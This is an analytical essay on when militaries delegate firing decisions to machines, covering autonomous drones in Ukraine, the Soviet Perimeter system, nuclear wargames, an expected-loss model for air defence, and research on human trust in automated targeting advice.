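By 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were using attack drones that could complete a strike without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had used an AI system to choose its own target.

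Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that they were using Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company belonging to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The software helps the drone distinguish a particular target from others in a database, lock on and steer to it. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. The Molniya reportedly chose its own target, but a Bumblebee pilot could choose the target and leave only the last stretch to the software, so it is unclear how much the brigade delegates.

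The soldiers' account most directly supports jamming as the reason for automation, and jamming hampers pilots whichever side is winning. A shortage of soldiers is also a plausible reason, but it should lead to a different kind of automation. Software that steers the last few hundred metres still needs one pilot for each drone, although it may let a less skilled pilot hit the target. An army needs far fewer operators if one person can send out ten drones and leave them to find their own targets.

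The soldiers did not say that they used the drones because Ukraine was losing. This is weak evidence against desperation as a motive, since officers rarely admit in public that they expect defeat. Drone companies also have a commercial reason to talk about jamming, because it is a problem their products can solve.

Comparing the two armies provides weak evidence against desperation as the main cause. If it were, one would expect Ukraine to delegate more to machines, since Russia has the larger population and has been the attacker since 2022. Yet the Molniya is Russian, and so is the V2U, which can reportedly also select targets without an operator. Both armies jam each other's drones, which is a better explanation than desperation for why both have automated.

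Still, the two sides aren't directly comparable, because errors have different consequences for each. Many Ukrainian drones fly over Ukrainian land, where a mistaken attack may kill Ukrainian civilians or soldiers. Ukraine also depends on foreign governments that might object to such weapons. These reasons for restraint could hide the effect of desperation. The petrol station strike also doesn't show that Russia had become more tolerant of error, since the people who programmed the drone may have wanted it to hit such places.

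Comparing one army's standing orders when it was winning and when it was losing would give better evidence. If a Ukrainian brigade stopped requiring a pilot to confirm each strike after it lost ground, while jamming and staffing stayed the same, desperation would be a likely cause. Neither army publishes the records needed for this comparison.

### Strong countries automate too

The United States and Israel have automated their forces while fighting much weaker enemies. The Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects under way by 2021, according to Andersen's 2023 Atlantic article, *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Israel has long had the Harpy, which hunts radars by itself, and it has used software to suggest targets in its war against Hamas in Gaza.

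A country need not be desperate to adopt military AI, or even to let a weapon choose its own targets. Rich countries have the money and engineers to develop these systems, and they want to protect their soldiers and stay ahead of rivals. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the Pentagon expects a military advantage from AI and is therefore reluctant to rule out much besides letting it decide to use nuclear weapons.

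These cases are weaker evidence on whether desperation makes a country accept more errors. Many military AI projects give a machine no authority to fire. In Gaza, for example, officers rather than software were supposed to approve the strikes. A country that is winning can also choose not to field a weapon it has doubts about, as the Pentagon did with the loitering weapon LOCAAS. A losing country with nothing else to use might have fielded it.

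Andersen suggests that American generals might give AI a larger role in command if they found themselves outmatched by Chinese AI, or feared they soon would be. Fear of future defeat could motivate a strong country much as actual defeat motivates a weak one. But almost any arms programme could come from fear of some future defeat. If all such fear counted as desperation, the theory would explain very little because it would fit every case.

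### Retaliating after the leaders are dead

Nuclear retaliation is an extreme case of the argument for delegation. An attack could kill the leaders and cut their communications within minutes, but a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. In the early Cold War, American radar stations would have given the president an hour or more of warning of a bomber attack. Andersen notes that intercontinental missiles cut this to less than 30 minutes, and that missiles launched from submarines near the coast cut it to 15 minutes or less.

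A government can prepare for this through pre-delegation, which means granting authority in advance that takes effect under stated conditions. It can give that authority to people. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that for three decades the United States kept crews in the air who could order a retaliatory launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed.

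The Soviet Union had particular reason to worry about its communications. A. S. Kalashnikov, a Soviet missile tester, calculated that after an all-out attack only 2 percent of the surviving silos could launch, because the command links were weak. Two research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 percent. Nearly all the former Soviet officials interviewed for a Pentagon-sponsored study had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first, according to Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

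The Soviet answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which began operating in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it, described the system to Thompson. In that account it works as follows:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down.
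4. If the links are dead, the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.
5. If that person decides to launch, command missiles take off and radio launch orders to the nuclear weapons that have survived.

Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch but do not have to. In his account, the machine determines when launch authority passes from the country's leaders to a duty officer, who might be 25 years old.

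Other accounts leave out this last human decision. Andersen writes that once Perimeter was on and had detected an attack, all the remaining missiles "would be launched". The Moscow Times (2020) also describes it as triggering launches automatically. Former Soviet officials also disagree with each other. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had explored an automatic trigger but stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others told the same interviewers that the military had deployed such a trigger, to be activated only in a crisis.

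The most detailed denial comes from Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. According to his interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), light, radiation and seismic sensors would have launched the command missiles if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the senior Communist Party official for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it on a general's advice, and the trigger was never built.

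Surikov's account fits Yarynich's, since Yarynich also said that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs. The Soviet Union most likely built the command missiles and the bunker but not a trigger that could bypass the crew. That would explain some of the disagreement, because people have used the name "Dead Hand" for both the crewed system and a fully automatic one. However, the evidence is mostly elderly men's memories of a secret programme, and Russia has had forty years to change the system. Andersen reports that a Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still on combat duty, and that a former commander said in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

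The duty officer might not be much of a safeguard. Like the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, the officer would have little information beyond what the system provided, and no working line to headquarters. Thompson also points out that soldiers learn to follow checklists. He asked Yarynich whether he would press the button himself, and Yarynich could not say.

### Whether Perimeter was an act of desperation

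In 1985 the Soviet Union was not losing a war with the United States, but its leaders feared losing the ability to retaliate. A government can fear this in peacetime, even with thousands of warheads. Gambling for resurrection doesn't explain Perimeter well either, because leaders killed in Moscow could not stay in power. The system could benefit them only while they were alive, by affecting what they or the Americans did.

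The Soviet military kept Perimeter secret even from its own arms negotiators, so the system could not have deterred the Americans. According to Yarynich and another former official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who believed that retaliation would happen anyway could switch on Perimeter and wait to see whether the warning was false.

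If this account is right, delegation made leaders less likely to launch on a false radar warning, since the system required explosions on Soviet soil. But it added the danger that sensors and communications could fail together, leaving a frightened officer to decide what had happened. Yarynich had a personal interest in presenting the system as a safety measure, but several of its features do fit that purpose. For example, it shut down while the General Staff could still answer, which a system meant only to guarantee revenge would not need to do.

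McGuire thinks the Russians automated because they did not trust their own people to carry out a launch order, whereas American leaders are confident that theirs would obey. Such distrust would explain a fully automatic trigger, but it fits poorly with a system that leaves the final choice to an unsupervised officer in a bunker.

Some Americans have wanted a similar system. In 2019 Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, two defence academics, argued that faster missiles had left the president too little time and that AI should be able to order retaliation. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that he strongly supported military AI but that nuclear command was "the one area I pause". McGuire sees little benefit in taking the decision away from the president, because the United States already has backup arrangements in case an attack kills its leaders.

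### The International Crisis Wargame

Officials under pressure may find automation more attractive than these peacetime statements suggest. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how players would react if they feared losing control of their nuclear forces. The 580 players in their International Crisis Wargame ranged from students to a former head of state. They played in about 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand.

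Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power, "Our State". In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region, seizes the region and threatens to use nuclear weapons to keep it. In the second, the neighbour invades Our State itself, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers striking first. Each team wrote one plan per scenario and did not face a live opponent.

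The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group learned that the enemy had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Teams in the second had such a weapon to use against the enemy. Teams in the third had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and teams in the fourth had neither.

Fear of losing command did not make teams strike first. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 percent did in the second. All of those teams had the cyber weapon, which apparently made them overconfident. Teams that had only the weakness never used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert.

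But many teams with the weakness tried to ensure retaliation even if their orders could not get through. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the enemy so. It had adopted this plan in the first scenario, before the invasion. Allowing retaliation for an attack on the network was especially dangerous, because a computer failure that looked like an attack might have led to a nuclear launch.

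Jacquelyn Schneider told Andersen that in many games, players who feared a complete breakdown of command wanted to automate nuclear launch entirely. The published paper supports a more cautious conclusion, because it reports that "many teams" turned to pre-delegation or automation without giving a count or separating the two. Some plans are also ambiguous. One team wanted to bring its forces "to an autonomous level", which could mean letting a computer launch or letting officers act without orders.

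The players also didn't have to explain how their plans would work. Andersen asks whether anyone could have built an automatic launch system before the crisis ended. Within minutes, a desperate government can loosen orders or switch on a weapon it already owns, but it probably can't design and test a new nuclear command system during an invasion.

The game is better evidence about fear of losing command than about desperation, because the researchers randomly varied the threat to the command network but not whether the team was losing. The second scenario was more dangerous than the first, but without a count of automated plans in each, we can't tell whether the invasion made players more willing to delegate. One team did link launch to defeat. It planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if the enemy attacked with nuclear weapons or if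 "we lose the war". A threat to launch after losing a conventional war comes much closer to desperation than Perimeter did, but this one came from a single team among about 115.

In Schneider's later game about Taiwan, players generally wanted to keep people involved in firing decisions. This may be because they still had control and did not want to give it up, whereas many players in the nuclear game expected to lose it anyway. If so, better communications would reduce the pressure to automate. Schneider and colleagues recommend nuclear command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that one attack cannot cut off every order. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised networks are efficient but can give states a reason to escalate to nuclear use deliberately.

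## How the conditions combine

Commanders usually face several of these conditions at once. A carrier group in a crisis, for example, may have valuable ships, crowded skies and only a small chance of being attacked. A simple model of expected loss shows how much each condition matters as the others change.

### The model

The model compares two ways of running the same defence for a day: a person approves each shot, or the machine fires by itself. It uses these quantities:

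- a is the number of real attacks per day.
- n is the number of harmless tracks that come within range per day.
- mH and mM are the chances that an attack gets through under human and machine control.
- fH and fM are the chances of firing at any one harmless track under human and machine control.
- L is the loss if an attack gets through.
- C is the cost of one mistaken shot, including any risk that it starts a war.

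Under human control the expected cost per day is a × mH × L + n × fH × C. Under machine control it is a × mM × L + n × fM × C. The second sum is smaller, and delegating pays, when

a(mH − mM)L > n(fM − fH)C

The left side is the harm the machine prevents by stopping more attacks, and the right side is the harm from its additional mistakes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed the same kind of comparison for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults in a system.

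In an invented example, 50 harmless tracks come within range of a warship each day. The crew often react too late, so 40 percent of attacks get past them, but they fire at only one harmless track in 5,000. The machine lets 10 percent of attacks through and fires at one harmless track in 1,000.

A quiet patrol, with one attack expected every hundred days, would face 10 attacks and 50,000 harmless tracks over a thousand days. The crew would let four attacks through and fire at 10 harmless tracks, while the machine would let one through and fire at 50. Delegating the decision to the machine would prevent three losses but add 40 mistaken shots, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a loss (L) is more than about 13 times the harm from a mistaken shot (C).

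In open war, with two attacks a day, the machine prevents 600 losses over the same period and still adds only 40 mistakes. L then only has to exceed a fifteenth of C. The table adds three variations: a saturation attack that gets past the crew 90 percent of the time, a patrol in nearly empty skies, and a crisis in which a mistaken shot does 100 times as much harm as usual.

| Situation | a | n | mH | Delegating pays if L exceeds |
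|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 0.01 | 50 | 0.4 | 13 C |
| Quiet patrol, nearly empty skies | 0.01 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.27 C |
| Quiet patrol in a crisis | 0.01 | 50 | 0.4 | 1,300 times the usual C |
| Open war | 2 | 50 | 0.4 | C/15 |
| Open war, saturation attack | 2 | 50 | 0.9 | C/40 |

Even in wartime, air defences can face about as many harmless tracks per attack as they would on a quiet patrol. The hypothetical patrol has 5,000 harmless tracks for every attack, and the hypothetical war has 25. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003 at 4,000 to 1. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* points out that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so the ratio for aircraft was even worse. Because *a* was zero for aircraft, no asset was valuable enough to justify firing at them automatically.

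### How one condition changes the effect of another

The formula multiplies an asset's value, L, by mH − mM, the chance of losing the asset if a person decides minus the chance if a machine does. The value therefore matters only to the extent that the machine is more likely to save the asset. When officers have several minutes to approve a launch, the difference may be close to zero, and whether the missile is heading for a village or a capital city hardly affects the case for letting the machine decide. For a tank crew, mH is close to one, so even a modest L is enough to justify it.

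The number of harmless tracks can matter more than the value of the ship being defended. Cutting those tracks from 50 a day to one lowers the break-even value of L by a factor of 50. The ship would have to be worth 50 times as much to have the same effect, and even an aircraft carrier has only about 25 times as many people aboard as a frigate.

A crisis raises the threshold a hundredfold only if L stays the same. A successful attack can also start a war, so L may rise along with C and cancel some or all of that increase. A captain will therefore keep a person in the loop more often than they should under the model if they think only about the danger of shooting first, and less often if they think only about being hit.

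Desperation changes the ratio of L to C. If losing one more air base would lose the war, L includes the whole defeat. A leader gambling for resurrection may also ignore most of C, because it falls on other people. In the invented quiet patrol, a leader who counts only a tenth of C would delegate once L passed 1.3 times the true value of C. Desperation can also exhaust the crew, who then miss more attacks and make more mistakes. But if the machine stops no more attacks than the crew would and makes more mistakes, even a desperate commander gains nothing by delegating.

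The UN's disarmament research institute ran exercises that give some support to the idea that these conditions interact. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes how 198 experts from 75 countries considered four land attacks in a war between two states. The scenarios varied whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether its location was known, and how much danger civilians were in. For each step of an attack, the experts chose among direct human control, a human in the loop, a human on the loop and full autonomy.

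In most scenarios, the experts leaned towards strict human control of the firing step. When the target's location was known and civilians faced little or no risk, their choices spread almost evenly over all four options. This fits the model, where a low n and a low C make delegation easier to justify, but the spread also means that not everyone favoured delegation even under these conditions. Some experts objected that the scenarios left out their own side's forces and the enemy's capabilities. These are a and L in the model, and the left side of the inequality can't be calculated without them. The organisers collected the scores to start discussion, not as statistics.

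### Where to set the threshold

So far the machine's error rates have been fixed, but its designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, describes this tradeoff. A detector usually receives stronger evidence from a real target than from a harmless object, but some harmless objects produce stronger evidence than some real targets. Whoever sets the detector chooses how strong the evidence must be before it responds. Lowering that threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms.

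*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. At one threshold, radiologists might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a more lenient threshold, they might find 95 cancers and flag 50 healthy women. The radiologists are equally skilled in both cases. The paper's other examples of the same kind of problem include judging whether an approaching plane intends to attack a ship.

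The best threshold depends on how common real targets are and on what each error costs. In the symbols used here, and assuming that a shot at a real attacker stops it, a defence should fire when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless object, where

β = (n / a) × (C / L)

If L equals C, the threshold β is 25 in the invented war and 5,000 on the quiet patrol. According to Swets and colleagues, people mostly use thresholds between about one fifth and five in practice. Firing from a ship on quiet patrol would therefore require evidence a thousand times stronger than a strict diagnostician normally demands, and a radar track seldom provides evidence that strong.

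The delegation rule is a cruder version of the same calculation. Dividing both sides of the inequality by aL and by (fM − fH) gives

(mH − mM) / (fM − fH) > β

With the invented numbers, the left side is 0.3 / 0.0008, or 375. The machine provides 375 units of extra protection for each unit of extra false firing, so delegating is worthwhile whenever β is below 375.

Under this form of the rule, a commander may not have to choose between the crew's errors and the machine's. The theory measures a detector's skill, separately from its threshold, by d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average evidence from targets and from harmless objects, in standard deviations. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, the hypothetical crew has a d′ of 3.8 and the machine 4.4. If the machine's threshold were raised until it fired at only one harmless track in 5,000, like the crew, it would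 still stop about 80 percent of attacks, compared with the crew's 60 percent. The right side of the original inequality would then be zero, and delegating would be worthwhile for any asset.

Real errors may not follow such simple curves. The Tornado's whole descent matched Patriot's programmed description of a missile, so a moderately stricter threshold might have made no difference. Still, the calculation shows why a military should check whether it can retune a machine before deciding the machine is too dangerous to use.

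Someone also has to choose the threshold long before the engagement, and that person's idea of L and C may differ from the commander's. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) calculates how much a rational operator would contribute to the decision to fire. It measures this contribution as the share of uncertainty about whether the weapon fires that remains once the machine's classification of the object is known. When the machine was a much better detector than the operator and their thresholds were similar, the operator's share was below 10 percent. When their thresholds differed more than tenfold, it rose to between 40 and 50 percent, because the operator had good reason to overrule a machine built around other priorities.

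### When the crew and the machine see the same thing

The model treats the human and machine error rates, fH and fM, as independent, but a crew usually decides with the machine's classification on the screen. If they approve whatever it recommends, fH rises until it equals fM. The right side of the inequality then falls to zero, and delegation appears to have no downside because the person no longer prevents mistakes and only adds delay. The military could remove the person, as the inequality implies, or give them information other than the machine's classification.

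Douer and Meyer's model shows what a second source of evidence is worth. If a person and a machine observe unrelated properties of a target, such as its shape in a camera and its radar signature, their best combined skill is

d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the machine²)

A person with a d′ of 3 and a machine with a d′ of 4 could together reach 5. They would usually fall short because the machine gives the person only a label, without the detail behind it. They would fall much further short if the person's evidence came from the same radar as the machine's. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado were in that position and could add very little. *Systems with Human Monitors*, which models a person and a machine watching partly related channels, finds that the best threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the pair.

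Douer and Meyer also find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can contribute equally, since both have the same information and can reach the same decisions. But their model leaves out time, which is often the main difference between the two in air defence.

### Error rates that nobody knows

No commander has reliable values for mH, mM, fH and fM in the next battle, and even the results of past battles are hard to establish. In 1991, a Patriot battery could record that its interceptor had exploded near the calculated meeting point, but not whether it had destroyed the missile. Eight years later, after two official Army studies and a rival analysis by two MIT scientists, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) were still reviewing the competing estimates in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*.

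Tests help only if they resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. Long after Patriot mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, was still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to check the Army's models and simulations. The request appeared in its report for fiscal 2017, which also called for better training to prepare operators for combat.

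The error rate also depends on where the machine is used. A rate measured in tests over the open sea would be a poor guide to performance in a harbour full of ferries. *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, from POGO, an American group that investigates government waste, argues that Patriot was designed for a very narrow set of threats and now faces a much wider one. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar point about newer systems. It considers the spread of modern AI into more kinds of operation a more urgent problem than autonomy itself, because older autonomous weapons worked within tighter bounds.

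The answer can depend heavily on these unknown rates. The invented machine fires at one harmless track in 1,000, while Patriot hit about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights in 2003. If both false-firing rates in the example were 20 times lower, the quiet-patrol threshold would fall from 13 C to about two thirds of C. A commander who does not know which figure is closer to the true rate cannot use the model to decide whether to delegate on patrol. The model is most useful when large errors in the inputs do not change its answer, as in open war, where the threshold is already so low that rates 20 times lower would make no difference to the decision.

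### Costs that resist comparison

L and C are also hard to compare because they may fall on different people. The commander needs only their ratio, which is easier to estimate than either amount, but even the ratio involves a moral judgement. Suppose only deaths count, a successful attack kills 37 people, as on the Stark, and a mistaken shot kills 290, as on the Iranian airliner. L is then about an eighth of C. With the invented error rates, delegating would not be worthwhile on quiet patrol but would be in open war, and the break-even point would be about one attack a day.

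That calculation gives a foreign passenger and an American sailor equal weight. A navy that counted each passenger as a tenth of a sailor would delegate when it expected one attack every ten days. Two officers who agreed on every fact about the weapon and the threat could still set the switch differently because they weighed the lives differently. Both might be unable to state the weight they used, but others could infer a range for it from their choices if they knew the error rates.

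Average cost may also be the wrong guide. A government might accept a small yearly loss of drones but refuse any measurable chance of shooting down an airliner, whatever the expected cost. It could set an upper limit on fM and choose the setting that stops the most attacks within that limit. Swets and colleagues list this as one possible goal for a diagnostic test. This approach avoids putting a price on a passenger's life, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

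### One fault in many weapons

The inequality includes the expected number of mistakes but not whether they happen together. Suppose 20 batteries use the same software, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft on any given day. If the faults are independent, the chance of a shootdown somewhere that day is about 2 percent, and almost always only one aircraft will be lost. If one unusual condition triggers the same fault in every battery, there is a 0.1 percent chance each day of losing 20 aircraft at once. In both cases, the average loss is one aircraft every 50 days.

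Losing 20 aircraft in one night could ground an allied air force or bring down a government. If that is 200 times as bad as losing one aircraft, the shared fault has ten times the expected harm of the independent faults, and C in the model should be ten times as large.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that autonomous weapons could cause mass fratricide. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it. A human in the loop can refuse the next shot, but an autonomous weapon might keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type might be doing the same. Better testing reduces the danger, but Scharre argues that complex systems will eventually fail in ways nobody predicted.

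Human crews share errors too. The Army had taught every Patriot crew to trust the software, and the Gettysburg's crew fired at a second jet moments after the first. But crews differ in experience and temperament, and they can hear about a mistake over the radio. After the Tornado was lost, commanders could order every battery to change its procedures. A force with identical machines needs an equally quick way to stop them all, but hackers could target that mechanism, and one mistaken order could disarm the whole defence.

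### An opponent who changes the inputs

An enemy who understands how the defender decides can try to provoke the wrong choice. The experts in Persi Paoli and colleagues' exercises said that engineers adapt roads to help self-driving cars, while an enemy will jam, deceive and hide from autonomous weapons.

**Cheap mass attacks** raise a, but each drone usually does less damage than a missile. If ten times as many attackers each do a tenth of the harm, aL stays the same. These attacks put pressure on the defender mainly by overwhelming the crew, which raises mH. The defender may then switch to automatic fire against a raid that does little damage, putting friendly aircraft in the area at greater risk.

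Decoys are harmless objects built to look like attackers, so both the crew and the machine will often fire at them. Each shot uses up an interceptor, and that loss matters more now because Western forces are firing interceptors far faster than industry can replace them, according to The Washington Times. A ship with 40 interceptors that fires one at each of 10 missiles and 30 decoys has none left for the next raid. Defenders can also waste interceptors when the enemy intends no deception. Iraq's badly built Scud missiles broke up in flight in 1991, and at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriot interceptors fired in that war went after debris or false targets.

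Civilian traffic raises both n and C, so an attacker who flies drones along an airline route makes automatic fire more dangerous for the defender. If the defender responds by requiring human approval, the attacker can follow with a raid too fast for people to handle. In the invented war, increasing the harmless tracks from 50 a day to 500 raises the threshold from a fifteenth of C to two thirds of C, which is enough to reverse the choice for many ships.

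An enemy might also try to cause friendly fire deliberately. Scharre lists enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the possible causes of mass fratricide. A state that wanted to divide an alliance could send enough drones to push one member's defences into automatic mode while another member's aircraft were returning to base. The defender can make this harder by automating fire against only some kinds of target, instead of using a single switch for all of them. A battery that fires automatically only at objects moving like ballistic missiles gives the enemy less to exploit, provided that a friendly jet never moves like one. Changing the settings unpredictably might also help, though it would confuse friendly pilots as well as the enemy.

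### Switching back

An automatic setting that suits a war can do harm if it is left on afterward. If the invented ship kept its weapons in automatic through 90 days of quiet patrol, it would on average fire 3.6 more mistaken shots than under human control and prevent about 0.25 successful attacks.

The commander first has to recognise that the danger has passed. If L equals C, the machine should decide whether to fire as long as the commander expects more than about one attack a week. Suppose the commander thinks it equally likely that the war has ended or that it continues at two attacks a day. If attacks arrive at random, a day without one is seven times as likely in peace as in war. After two days without an attack, the commander should expect only about one every three weeks, and the ship should go back to requiring human approval to fire. But the enemy may also be quiet because it is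 saving missiles for one large raid, so a cautious commander will want other evidence that the danger has passed, such as a ceasefire or launchers returning to their depots.

The commander may also have a personal interest in delaying the return to human approval. If a missile hits the day after someone restores it, everyone will know who made the change. But if the weapon stays automatic and shoots down a friendly aircraft a month later, the blame may spread across the designers, the crew and the officer who first switched it on.

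Long use of automatic mode can also make human crews worse at deciding when to fire, because they lose practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Suppose that after some years the invented crew lets 60 percent of attacks through and fires at one harmless track in 1,250. The quiet-patrol threshold drops from 13 C to 2 C, and automatic mode looks far more attractive although the machine is no better than before. To keep human control a workable option, a military has to keep training crews to make the decisions it has given to the machine.

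The Army's use of Patriot is evidence that settings persist and that armies can reverse them. The Army came to rely on automatic mode after the missile attacks of 1991 and was still using it twelve years later in a war with very few missiles. This may have been habit, or planners may have made a fresh choice that turned out badly because they expected Iraq to fire many more missiles than it did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the Army has stopped using the mode because of past friendly fire, though the system still has it. The deaths of allied airmen prompted this change, rather than the end of a threat.

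The change is also surprising given the model. American forces used large numbers of interceptors against Iranian missiles in 2026, and the benefits of delegating should most easily outweigh the harm from errors during a heavy ballistic missile attack. If Patriot crews approved each shot throughout, they may have had more time than Hawley thought possible, or the Army may now put much more weight on avoiding mistaken shots than it did in 2003.

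Permission to fire automatically could instead expire unless somebody renewed it. *Decision Age* (2026), a study of the age of the information behind military decisions, notes that a track symbol two seconds old looks the same to an operator as one four minutes old. It proposes dividing the information's age by the greatest age at which it still supports the decision, and showing operators the result. A number above one would mean the decision was out of date. The study also suggests, but has not tested, letting delegated authority to fire lapse at a set age, and it leaves the limit to policymakers.

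The same approach could apply to the intelligence used to justify an automatic setting, with a limit of days instead of seconds. A commander would have to restate each morning that an attack was likely, and an inquiry could later check the reasons. The permission could lapse in the middle of a raid, so the system would need to warn the crew well beforehand. The problem will be especially acute in Ukraine when airliners return to Kyiv. The number of harmless aircraft near the city's gun turrets will rise from almost none to hundreds a day, and any turret that can fire by itself will need new rules before the first flight lands.

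## How people judge the machine

An officer who does not know a weapon's error rates still has to decide how much to rely on it. That decision depends largely on trust, which may come from training, a demonstration or one bad experience, and may be far higher or lower than the error rates would justify. Psychologists have studied this mismatch for decades in cockpits and control rooms. More recently, researchers have tested how soldiers and civilians treat a machine's advice about targets, and whether they approve of autonomous weapons. Few of these studies closely reproduce the choice a captain faces over whether to switch on an automatic mode.

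### Too much trust and too little

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave researchers basic terms for these mistakes in *Humans and Automation* (1997). People misuse automation when they rely on it too much, and disuse it when they neglect a machine that would have helped. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a task without considering the effect on the people who still have to work with the machine. An operator who approves a wrong classification out of habit is misusing the system. An army that drills its operators to trust faulty software, as Hawley says the US Army did with Patriot, comes closer to abuse.

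In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust can exceed what the machine can do (over-trust) or fall short of it (under-trust). Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance, which is a behavior. A crew facing twenty missiles may distrust an automatic mode but rely on it anyway because they cannot keep up without it.

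The right amount of trust also changes with the situation, even if the machine stays the same. The invented warship's machine labels 90 percent of real attackers as hostile, along with one harmless track in 1,000. Suppose the operator would wrongly dismiss 40 percent of real attackers, almost never mistakes a harmless track for an attacker, and makes errors unrelated to the machine's. If the machine labels a track hostile and the operator thinks it harmless, then

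odds of an attack = (attackers / harmless tracks) × (0.9 / 0.001) × 0.4

In the invented war, with 25 harmless tracks for every attacker, the machine is right about 94 percent of the time. On quiet patrol, with 5,000 harmless tracks per attacker, the operator is right about 93 percent of the time. A crew who learned in wartime to believe the machine would therefore be badly wrong to keep believing it on patrol.

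Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example, on the grounds that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. The Navy's inquiry, however, suggests that the crew misread the system's output under stress rather than distrusted it.

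### Following bad advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people follow worthless advice from a machine. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemy fighters and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Participants never learned whether they had been right. They knew that the robot could make mistakes and that, in the simulation, an error could kill children.

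When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification 58 percent of the time, and the 423 people in the second, online experiment did so 67 percent of the time. In the first experiment, 72 percent of initial answers were correct, compared with 54 percent of final answers after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than random guessing. Participants deferred to a machine that gave its answers in a text box almost as often as to one with a face and gestures.

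Participants seem to have deferred to the robot mainly because they thought it was good at the task. Online participants rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring would have been sensible if they had been right, and they had little chance of discovering that they were wrong. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should expect a robot that is right 90 percent of the time to disagree with them in about four trials out of twelve. The robot in the study disagreed in about six. Few people would notice the difference, so a lack of feedback may explain the result better than gullibility. Patriot crews in 2003 were similarly unaware of how their system went wrong.

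In Holbrook and colleagues' memory test, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so they gave some weight to the harm a wrong shot would do, even in a game. But the researchers stress that the test does not resemble real targeting.

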